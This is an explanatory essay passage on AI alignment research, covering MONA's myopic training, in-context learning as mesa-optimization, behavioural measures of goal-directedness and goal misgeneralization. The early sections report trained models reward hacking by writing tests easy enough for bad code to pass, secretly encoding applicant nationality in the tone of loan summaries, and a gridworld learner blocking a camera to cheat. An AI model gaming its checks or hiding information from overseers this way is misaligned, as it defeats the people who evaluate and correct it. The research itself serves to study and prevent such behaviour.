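If steering depends on credit for later results, training could withhold that credit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this against reward hacking, where a learner earns a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the present reward and the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the rewards that follow with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards.

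In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Over ten runs, ordinary training led the model to write tests so easy that bad code could pass them. With MONA, the model received less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed one applicant from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more doubtfully. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and scored about as well as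 possible without using nationality.

A third experiment used a small grid where a learner was supposed to push one box into a hole but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the learner cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. In the best such run, the learner did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the learner may not have had time to learn either behaviour.

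The overseer's judgements must not come from observed consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries, the hidden code for nationality returned. The user model fitted to past clicks had the same flaw, since it also brought consequences back into a score meant to exclude them.

Some researchers see short horizons as the problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate ratings favours instant gratification over people's long-term welfare. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for well-being, similarly criticizes responses that validate users in the moment. MONA partly avoids this objection because only the optimization is short-sighted, while the overseer can consider the long term. But it can't prevent flattery that wins approval in a single reply. It may also rule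 out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

It is also unclear how much steering increases in practice when the horizon is longer. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable. In simulated dialogues, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that optimizing directly for predicted long-run retention raised it less than half as much as optimizing a mixture of 26 signals. Rewarding only the length of users' messages made the users more distressed and led them to ruminate. Optimizing a short-term measure can therefore affect users badly even when optimizing a long-term objective achieves little.

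MONA's proof also covers only the learner's own optimization. Developers still run another outer loop when they compare finished models and keep the ones that score best. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users may stop sending a model the kinds of request it handles badly. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. It scores 60% when users send equal numbers of each, but 90% once they stop sending hard ones. Developers who select models by that score could favour one that discourages hard requests, even if its training optimized only the next reply.

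## A transformer that fits a model to its prompt

Outer loops optimize a training process from outside, but researchers have also found optimization inside trained networks, where it runs each time the network processes a prompt. A large language model often does a new task better if the prompt contains a few worked examples, even though its parameters stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and one explanation is that the network fits a small model to the examples as it reads them. Such a network could be a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, where the correct answers are easy to work out.

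### How one attention layer takes one gradient step

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of the prompt, called a token, into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. An attention layer updates each token's list using information from other tokens. It computes a query from the token being updated, and a key and a value from each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, weighting each by its score. Standard attention first uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention skips this step and uses the raw scores.

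Suppose the prompt contains the two points from the earlier regression, (1, 2) and (2, 3), as one token each, and the transformer has to predict y when x is 3. Suppose also that each example's x is its key and its y is its value, and that the new x is the query. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24. If the layer also multiplies this sum by a fixed factor of 0.1, it predicts 2.4.

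Gradient descent gives the same prediction. Starting from w = 0, one step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.8, which predicts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Both calculations multiply 0.1, 3 and 8 (the sum of each x times its y), but in different orders. The exact least-squares solution, w = 1.6, predicts 4.8, twice what a single layer predicts.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues presented this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), first posted in December 2022. Their layer also subtracts the new w's prediction from each y, which leaves 1.2 for the first point and 1.4 for the second. An identical second layer uses these remainders to add 0.1 × (3 × 1.2 + 6 × 1.4) = 1.2 to the prediction. The total, 3.6, is what gradient descent predicts after two steps, when w is 1.2. The layers reach this prediction without storing w in any token, by changing the data where ordinary gradient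 descent would change the parameter.

### What trained networks compute

The construction shows that a transformer can run gradient descent, but training might produce something else. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on a constant supply of new regression problems. Each problem typically had ten inputs, ten examples and its own random weights, so memorizing one problem didn't help with the next.

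A trained network with one linear attention layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size, and its predictions were almost identical. Two different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale. The loss stayed the same. Both methods also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training.

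The two-point example shows why they would. A step size of 0.2 happens to be perfect for (1, 2) and (2, 3), because it takes w from 0 to the best value, 1.6, in one step. If the second point is (3, 3) instead, the best w is 1.1, but the same step size takes w to 2.2. A layer with a fixed step size does well only on data similar to the data used to set that step size.

Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant called GD++ matched them closely. It shrinks the inputs as it runs, most strongly in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits every direction better. With five layers, though, averaging the trained and hand-built weights raised the loss, so the evidence that the two networks work in the same way is weaker there.

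Ordinary text doesn't put an example's input and output into one token. When they were in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy neighbouring tokens together in its first layer. It then matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

### The mesa-layer

Language models learn by predicting the next token rather than by solving ready-made regression problems. So in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next list of numbers in a sequence. In the simplest version, each list was the previous one multiplied by a random matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence used its own matrix, so to predict well, a network had to estimate the matrix from the earlier lists.

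A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. They also trained linear decoders, called probes, to predict the next item from a network's internal numbers. The probes predicted more accurately at each deeper layer, as expected if each layer improves the fit.

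For full transformers with softmax, the main evidence is that performance matched. Networks with three and seven layers had almost the same error as the same number of steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the networks. This is weaker than the evidence from single layers, where the weights themselves matched.

If networks use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should help. The researchers built one and called it the mesa-layer. For the two-point prompt, it computes w = 8/(5 + r), where r sets a penalty on large values of w. It predicts the exact 4.8 when r is 0, and 4 when r is 1. The layer updates a running multiplier after each example instead of starting again. When r is 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 after the first point and 1/6 after the second, which gives w = 8 × 1/6.

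A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed every other model von Oswald and colleagues tried, including seven-layer transformers. Standard transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper, which the researchers count as support for their account. This support is indirect because an exact solver would do well on these tasks whatever standard transformers compute.

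The mesa-layer also makes the word "mesa-optimizer" harder to apply. It solves a minimization problem exactly, using a closed-form estimator instead of search. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires search, so a network that replaced its search with a better, exact solution could stop counting as a mesa-optimizer.

### When training finds a gradient step

Several proofs now establish when training leads to gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies linear attention on random regression problems. It proves that the weights with the lowest possible training loss make a single layer take one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. However, the proof does not guarantee that training will reach those weights.

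Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied how a one-layer linear transformer learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Its weights start in a simple diagonal pattern. If the numbers in each sequence's first item are independent, with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to a model that performs one step of gradient descent on squared error.

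That step can still be a poor predictor. In these sequences, each number has the same size as the one before and differs only in phase (or sign, for real numbers). For a starting value x and a learned step size s, the network's prediction on a long sequence is the true value times s × x². Training minimizes the average squared error, (sx³ − x)², so s becomes the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, that is 3/15, or one fifth. Since x² averages 1, the network predicts a fifth of the true value on average. A larger step would suit typical sequences better, but it would overshoot badly on the few with large starting values.

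The same layer predicts perfectly if every sequence starts with a single non-zero number of fixed size, because one step size then suits them all. Zheng and colleagues prove that if every sequence starts with a list of ones, training doesn't lead to plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it leads to something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. So whether the network learns a gradient step and whether that step is useful both depend on the data.

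### Rival accounts

With the penalty included, the mesa-layer performs ridge regression. Ridge regression is one rival to gradient descent as an account of what trained transformers do. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate both. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) says the same group found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares. Von Oswald's group maintained that larger models also use gradient descent, with extra transformations of the data.

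Second-order methods are another candidate. Zheng and colleagues cite several papers suggesting that transformers with many layers can carry out efficient procedures such as Newton's method. For the two-point prompt, the hard part of least squares is dividing by 5. Newton's method can approximate 1/5 by repeatedly replacing a guess g with g(2 − 5g), which takes only multiplication and subtraction. Starting from 0.1, the guesses are 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199, which predict 2.4, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.78. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 predicts 2.4, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5. Because the first two predictions are the same, it may not be possible to tell which method a shallow network is using.

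On the Bayesian account, a transformer weights the tasks it was trained on by how well each fits the prompt, then averages their predictions. If the true slopes in training followed a normal distribution centred on zero, and the noise was also normal, this average is exactly the ridge regression prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves describe their learned algorithm as Bayesian inference in this sense. The accounts differ when the training data is different. Suppose every training task had a slope of either 1 or 2, with a noise variance of 0.25. Given the two points, the slope then has an 88% probability of being 2, and the Bayesian average at x = 3 is 5.64 instead of 4.8.

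Attention can also work by retrieval. An induction head finds earlier inputs that resemble the current one and returns a mixture of what followed them. With softmax, the scores of 3 and 6 from the two-point prompt become weights of about 5% and 95%, so the prediction is 2.95. Because the prediction is a mixture of 2 and 3, it can't exceed 3, however large x gets. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this kind of retrieval gets much worse as the number of inputs grows, while least squares hardly does. The first layer of their trained transformers depended on softmax, but with enough inputs they could replace any later layer with a linear one with little loss in performance.

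### A closed-form solution in 2026

Work in 2026 has not settled on one algorithm. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that trained networks can resemble least-squares, ridge or Bayesian estimators, depending on the model and the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes in-context learning as an algorithmic process shaped by the training distribution.

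Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, found a small transformer that computes the closed-form solution without taking gradient steps. Attention multiplies and adds, but the formula also requires division. The network divides using layer normalization, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. If a token holds 5, 0.0008, −0.0008 and −5, for example, the standard deviation is almost exactly 5/√2, so normalization divides 0.0008 by 5, apart from a constant factor. A fixed rescaling then gives 8/5, the best w for the two points.

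Hagiwara first built such a two-layer network by hand, then trained ten networks of the same size on prompts of 50 examples. In two of the ten, the normalization step correlated closely with the division that the formula needs (0.97 and 0.99). Hagiwara analysed the first in detail. Its output had almost exactly the form of the least-squares formula, and its average squared error was 0.000058. Gradient descent had an error of at least 0.043 after one step and needed four steps, probably more than two layers can compute, to reach 0.000061.

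This is good evidence about one network. In the other eight, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, but several predicted nearly as well, presumably by some other method. Hagiwara also trained the networks on least-squares answers instead of noisy outcomes, and suspects that the networks' small size may have favoured the formula. Larger networks have room for more gradient steps.

### Doubts about large pretrained models

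All these networks were trained on regression problems or artificial sequences. Shen and colleagues argue that the results are weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text, where tasks aren't laid out as lists of examples. They also note that the hand-built construction needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, whereas the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, are much denser. This difference isn't decisive, because many sets of weights compute the same function. The weights of Hagiwara's trained network didn't match the sparse hand-built version either.

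Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Although some versions of gradient descent take examples one at a time and do depend on order, LLaMA-7B's answers varied more with the order of eight examples than the results of those versions did.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same examples. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to change the model's parameters. The two methods produced different predictions. On one task, sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Prompting reached about 69% with far fewer examples. The researchers suggest that the examples in a prompt may mainly help the model identify a task it has already learned.

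These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model contains a small learner. Shen and colleagues looked for one by fine-tuning only part of a single layer, but they could not test every possible part. Von Oswald and colleagues also expected their account to explain only part of a complex process.

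*From Words to Numbers* (2024) shows that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from examples in a prompt, but it calls the role of gradient descent in pretrained models a matter of debate. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks what loss such a model would be minimizing, and how the model would determine that loss from a prompt in ordinary language. In the regression experiments, training had already fixed the loss.

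### One fixed loss

The same issue divided readers of the first paper. A forum summary titled *Paper* quotes the commenters davidad, who saw "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and nostalgebraist, who thought it vacuous to call the network an optimizer.

Nostalgebraist distinguished a program that takes any function and computes its slope from one that computes a single function, which happens to be the slope of something else. The attention layer is the second kind. It multiplies, adds and scales by 0.1, and squared error appears nowhere in it. On this view, it is fair to say that the network implements "gradient descent on squared loss" as long as the whole phrase names one fixed function, rather than a general method, gradient descent, that the network applies to squared loss.

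If someone decides to minimize the absolute error on the two-point prompt instead, the best prediction at x = 3 is 4.5, and one step of size 0.1 from zero gives 0.9. The layer still predicts 2.4, because it has no input for the loss. An engineer could build another layer for absolute error, but its loss would also be fixed. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes transformers that fit a model for yes-or-no outcomes, which uses a different but still specific loss.

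Nostalgebraist added that if a network with no changeable objective can be an optimizer, then so can any program, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. McGregor and colleagues proved a similar result about interpreting behaviour.

According to the summary, an optimizer should be retargetable, but the line between circuits that are retargetable and circuits that are not may not be sharp. Suppose a circuit switched between three losses depending on the prompt, or contained one parameter that someone could edit to change the loss. The summary suggests that there may be no clear cutoff for how much of the circuit a person could change before it became a new circuit instead of the old one with a new target, as with the word "agent".

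Real cases seem to fall in between. Writing the point (2, 3) twice in the prompt makes its error count double, so the writer has the same limited choice of objectives as with the weighted formula. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work in which a single transformer selects between procedures based on statistics of the prompt. Hagiwara gives the example of choosing the strength of the penalty in ridge regression. Such a network can change r in 8/(5 + r), but it still uses squared error.

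Von Oswald and colleagues gave regression examples to transformers that had been trained only to predict sequences. The networks improved with more examples, but they kept using the procedure they had learned for sequences, which treated every neighbouring pair of numbers as an example. In the prompt 1, 2, 2, 3, they would fit the intended pairs, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, along with an accidental one, 2 with 2. Exact least squares gives w = 1.33 on all three pairs, compared with 1.6 on the intended two. Training one extra token to separate the examples, with the rest of the network unchanged, improved the results considerably, so part of the task could be adjusted from the prompt.

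A layer with squared error built in fails the counterfactual test for agency, as does the descent program with its slope typed in. Forum commenters were also unsure how much these networks matter for safety, because the networks optimize how well a small model fits the prompt and never evaluate how their outputs affect the world. One commenter thought the results still removed one reason for reassurance, the idea that training would be unlikely to produce an internal optimizer at all. The results don't show whether training would favour an optimizer that pursues effects on the world.

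### Networks that learn while they act

The forum summary groups these results with two methods for networks that do act. RL² uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many tasks. The network receives its own past actions and rewards as inputs, so its internal state can carry what it learns from one attempt to the next. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict the actions in records of other learners' training, from their poor first attempts to their later successes. On a new task, the transformer continues this pattern of improvement.

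The writer Gwern used networks like these to argue against Turner's thesis that reward is not what a trained policy optimizes. Turner had limited the thesis to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without predicting their consequences. Gwern argued that model-free training can produce a model-based learner, which predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to seek reward.

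In Gwern's example, a network repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards and has trained through many such swaps chooses left perhaps five more times, gets nothing, and switches to right with no change to its parameters. Gwern describes this network as having learned a Bayesian model of its environment, even though the training algorithm contains no such model.

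Five failures is a reasonable number. Suppose such a network takes the place of the mouse on ice and has been going right. Going right finds cheese 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time if someone has moved the cheese, so each failure multiplies the odds that the cheese has moved by 7/3. If the network initially assigns a 2% probability to the cheese having just moved, it takes five failures in a row to raise that probability above 50%.

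However, each success lowers the odds by the same factor, so a rule that only counts successes and failures, and switches once failures outnumber successes by five, makes exactly the same choice as the Bayesian calculation. Gwern similarly notes that a simple rule based on recent rewards, which needs little compute, could replace the model-based learner once that learner has solved the problem. The quick switch is good evidence that the network learns from its rewards, but not that it contains a model. Someone would have to look for a model in the network itself.

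Gwern also doubts that there is a real boundary between frozen and changing parameters. If training continued through enough swaps, a large enough network with no memory might settle on parameters that a fixed number of further updates would switch from left to right, so that the updates would serve as its memory.

### Whether a frozen learner passes unaided

A frozen policy that always goes right failed the counterfactual test, and only the training process that produced it passed. The counting rule does better because it soon goes left if the cheese moves to the left. It also switches sides if the ice changes so that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. The policy that steps towards visible cheese couldn't adapt to that change in the ice.

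The test also requires the response to stop when the choice has no effect. If the ice carries the mouse to a random side, the mouse finds cheese half the time wherever the cheese is. The rule still changes sides occasionally, but the cheese's position doesn't affect how often. So the rule also meets this condition, without being retrained or redesigned. It seems to be one of the "proper agents" that a co-author of *Discovering Agents* had in mind.

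This verdict, like the one on the simple learner that replaced the mouse, depends on treating the policy as the side the network currently prefers, not the whole rule for choosing a side. That reading fits the repeated games that Kenton and colleagues describe. It also fits ordinary speech, since people say an animal has adapted even if its way of learning stayed the same.

Passing is still a modest achievement, because a counter and a threshold are enough to do it. The network adapts only to the kinds of changes its training prepared it for. A network trained only on swaps might never discover a lever that gives a reward on every third pull. The network also responds to the reward signal it receives as an input, which may differ from the cheese. If someone reversed that signal, the network would settle on the side with less cheese, so a causal model that included both the signal and the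 cheese would label the signal as the network's utility. In algorithm distillation, the apparent goal comes from the training histories. A transformer trained on the histories of a learner that sought low scores would presumably get better at scoring low.

Once training ends, the process that shaped such a network can no longer correct it. Gwern compares this to evolution, which has almost no influence on what a person does within one lifetime. A frozen network that learns from its own results can keep changing its behaviour after deployment, in response to rewards or records that its trainers never saw.

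Gwern expects something similar from language models, even without reinforcement learning. People and other agents wrote much of the text these models learn to predict, and a large enough model might learn to act as those agents do. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 chose training settings while its own parameters stayed fixed. Its good scores don't show whether it passes the counterfactual test, because it may have known from its training text which settings usually work. An experimenter could secretly reverse the effect of one setting and see whether the model changes its proposals to suit the new results. In a second trial, the scores would not depend on the proposals. If the model still responded to the reversal, that would show it was not adapting to improve its score.

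## Grid-world policies judged by behaviour alone

Counterfactual tests need experiments, but often people can only watch what a system does. Behavioural tests use only those observations, and researchers have mostly tried them in grid worlds, which are simulated maps where a system moves one square at a time. The maps are small enough for a computer to work out the best route to any square, so an observer can compare what a system did with what it would have done if it had a particular goal.

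### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description derives the behaviour from a function that the system optimizes. They test which kind of description makes the observed moves more probable. If the moves have probability A under the agent descriptions together and D under the device descriptions together, and the two kinds start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D).

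In the experiments, the system is a triangle that can move in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in the square ahead and to its own last move, which makes 24 situations. The observer starts with no idea what a device does in each situation and learns from the record. If the triangle has made a certain move k times in n visits to a situation, the observer gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit. Each agent description has one of the four balloons as its goal. If b of the first m moves were best moves towards that balloon, the next move is a best one with probability (b + 1)/(m + 2).

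Suppose the triangle has taken ten steps to the right along a corridor. The magenta balloon is further ahead and the others are behind. The goal of reaching magenta gives these moves a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. Reaching magenta was one of four equally likely goals, so A is about 1/44. The device descriptions give the same moves a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 10/13 = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87%.

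That seems too confident, since "keep going right" describes the ten steps well. The agent descriptions do better partly because they include a map and a route planner, whereas the observer has to learn a device's habits from nothing. Orseau and colleagues noticed a related danger, that almost everything may look like an agent if agent descriptions are not penalised for planning. For one choice of starting probabilities, they suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on complicated goals.

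In one trajectory, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Its moves have a probability of e^(−11.31) under the agent descriptions and e^(−18.16) under the device descriptions, which is about 940 times smaller, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9%. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favour a device by more than 200 million to one. The odds still clearly favour an agent when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

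Two other trajectories show how much the classification depends on which descriptions are listed. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall counts as a device. The list didn't include the goal of avoiding walls, though one could say the triangle has that goal. Another triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. It counts as a device if the agent descriptions allow only fixed goals, but as an agent by a wide margin if they allow an occasional change of goal.

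The test also allows only two answers, even when both are poor. After 100 random moves, it gave a 92% probability of a device. But assigning each possible move a probability of one quarter would have predicted those moves better than either kind of description.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better a goal predicts what a system does, the higher the score. Unlike the causal definition, MEG doesn't require separating mechanisms from other variables.

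The observer starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system could pursue that utility well or badly, so the observer needs a prediction for every level of success. For each level, the measure uses the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it, because any other policy would add an assumption. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β represents how rational the system is. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

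For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p(d) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where p(d) is the probability that the prediction gives to the decision d, n is the number of options, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what π really does. The score is therefore the improvement over guessing at random, using whichever β predicts best.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, each half the time, and goes to it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction also gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going to the cheese, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly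 predictable and scores 0.69. A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time, as often as a random one, and scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all decisions. A random policy scores 0. A policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one or, because β can be negative, the only worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69, which makes sense if the score is meant to test whether the mouse's behaviour towards the cheese could be accidental. Doubling every utility does not change the score, since halving β then gives the same predictions.

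"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. If the mouse's moves made no difference to whether it got cheese, every policy would have the same expected utility. The only prediction would then be the most random policy, so the score would be 0.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the system an extra square up. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square. The researchers scored policies against this reward and also against the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

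In the first experiment, the policies took the best move except a fraction ε of the time. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score against the real reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0, and the score against the network's utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

The first of those figures is surprisingly low. In the second experiment, an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8, so a small share of wrong moves seems to have removed most of the score. The likely reason is that the best β always gives a prediction that earns the same average reward as the policy. Slips beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, so the matching prediction has to be fairly random everywhere, even though the policy itself usually chose the best move. The network could avoid the problem by finding a utility function that gives the cliff less weight.

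The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal along the edge of the grid.

| Squares in the goal | Score against the real reward | Score against the network's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed when many policies would do well, so the first score mostly falls. The second stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for. For the one-square goal, the network's utility function scored lower than the real reward, which shows that the search for a utility function doesn't always find the best one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat its result as a lower bound.

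### The score of a regression

The measure also applies to the regression on (1, 2) and (2, 3) if w has finitely many possible values. Suppose these are 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. Only 1.6 minimises the squared error, so all programs that return it score the maximum, ln 5, or about 1.61. These programs include the closed-form formula, gradient descent and one that prints a stored 1.6 without reading the data.

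More data can distinguish a program that fits the data from one that returns a stored number. Suppose the second point is (2, 3) half the time and (2, 4) the other half, and the program may return only 1.6 or 2. In both cases the correct answer has a squared error 0.8 lower than the wrong one. A program that fits the data scores 0.69, while one that returns the stored number is correct half the time, like the mouse that always goes right, and scores 0.

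So far the target has been the loss. For a target in the outside world, suppose a bakery bakes 10w loaves, either 16 or 20, and the target is whether this matches the number it sells. The scores then depend on the target and on how the bakery's sales behave.

| Target | Program that fits the data | Program that always returns 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error | 0.69 | 0 |
| The value of w | 0 | 0.69 |
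| Loaves match sales, when sales follow the fitted line | 0.69 | 0 |
| Loaves match sales, when sales are 16 or 20 at random | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the fitting program scores as highly as a baker who is trying to avoid waste, though nothing in its code refers to bread. If the bakery stops using the program's answers, the score drops to 0 even though the code hasn't changed. The measure therefore can't distinguish between Skalse's two kinds of optimizer, the solver and the system that steers its surroundings, when someone has usefully connected the solver to its surroundings.

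The second row reverses the order of the two programs. A preference for 1.6 predicts the stored number perfectly, but no preference over w alone predicts a program that returns 1.6 and 2 equally often. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy can get the highest possible score if the target is its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. A low score may only mean that the observer overlooked the right variable.

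Even the loss is a safe target only if the observer fixes the preference in advance. The stored number's squared error is always 0.2 or 0.8, while the other answer's is always 0 or 1. An observer who can choose any function of the error can pick one that favours 0.2 and 0.8, and the stored number then scores 0.69.

### Success by accident

The program with the stored number resembles the rock that happens to block a pipe, which Kenton and colleagues used as an objection to the test of Orseau and colleagues. The rock is a fairly weak counterexample because "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can be, and an agent description could hardly be shorter. An accident would mislead the observer only if it looked complicated, and complicated accidents that serve a simple goal are rare.

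MEG is more vulnerable to this problem because it compares a goal only with random guessing. Suppose the rock could have had any of ten sizes, and only one of them blocks the pipe. Its score for blocking the pipe is then ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible. If the observer counts only the rock's actual size, the rock has one option and scores ln 1, which is 0. Neither score depends on the rock's behaviour.

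Observing more pipes would help. If the pipes came in ten widths, each fitting a different size of rock, this rock would block one in ten, no better than a rock of random size, and would score 0. But an observer with only one pipe would have to replace it with wider and narrower ones, which is the kind of experiment the counterfactual test requires. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with such interventions in future work.

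In a related case from Rajcic and Søgaard, the grid has no cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. MEG gives this mouse 0, but they point out that every possible behaviour also gets 0, so the lowest score is also the highest. This is a problem only if the score is supposed to show whether the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of evidence, and on that reading 0 is correct, because an observer couldn't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a grid that has none.

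Their example of two mice is harder to answer. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed probabilities, so it would not detect the bluff.

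### Two goals with the same training record

The score also depends on which situations the observer sees. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 if the cheese is on each side half the time. The same mouse scores 0.37 if the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. An observer who never saw the cheese on the left could not distinguish this mouse from one that wants cheese.

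Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this situation with trained neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the network still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

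Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The network kept its abilities in the new situation but used them for something other than the reward. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" succeed or fail together on every level, so any formula that scores the two goals on those levels gives both the same score.

Varying the training levels does help. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. A network trained with cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere, and location still influenced where the network went to some extent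 until the cheese appeared across quite a large region in training.

In another maze, the network learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the gem wasn't obviously the wrong choice.

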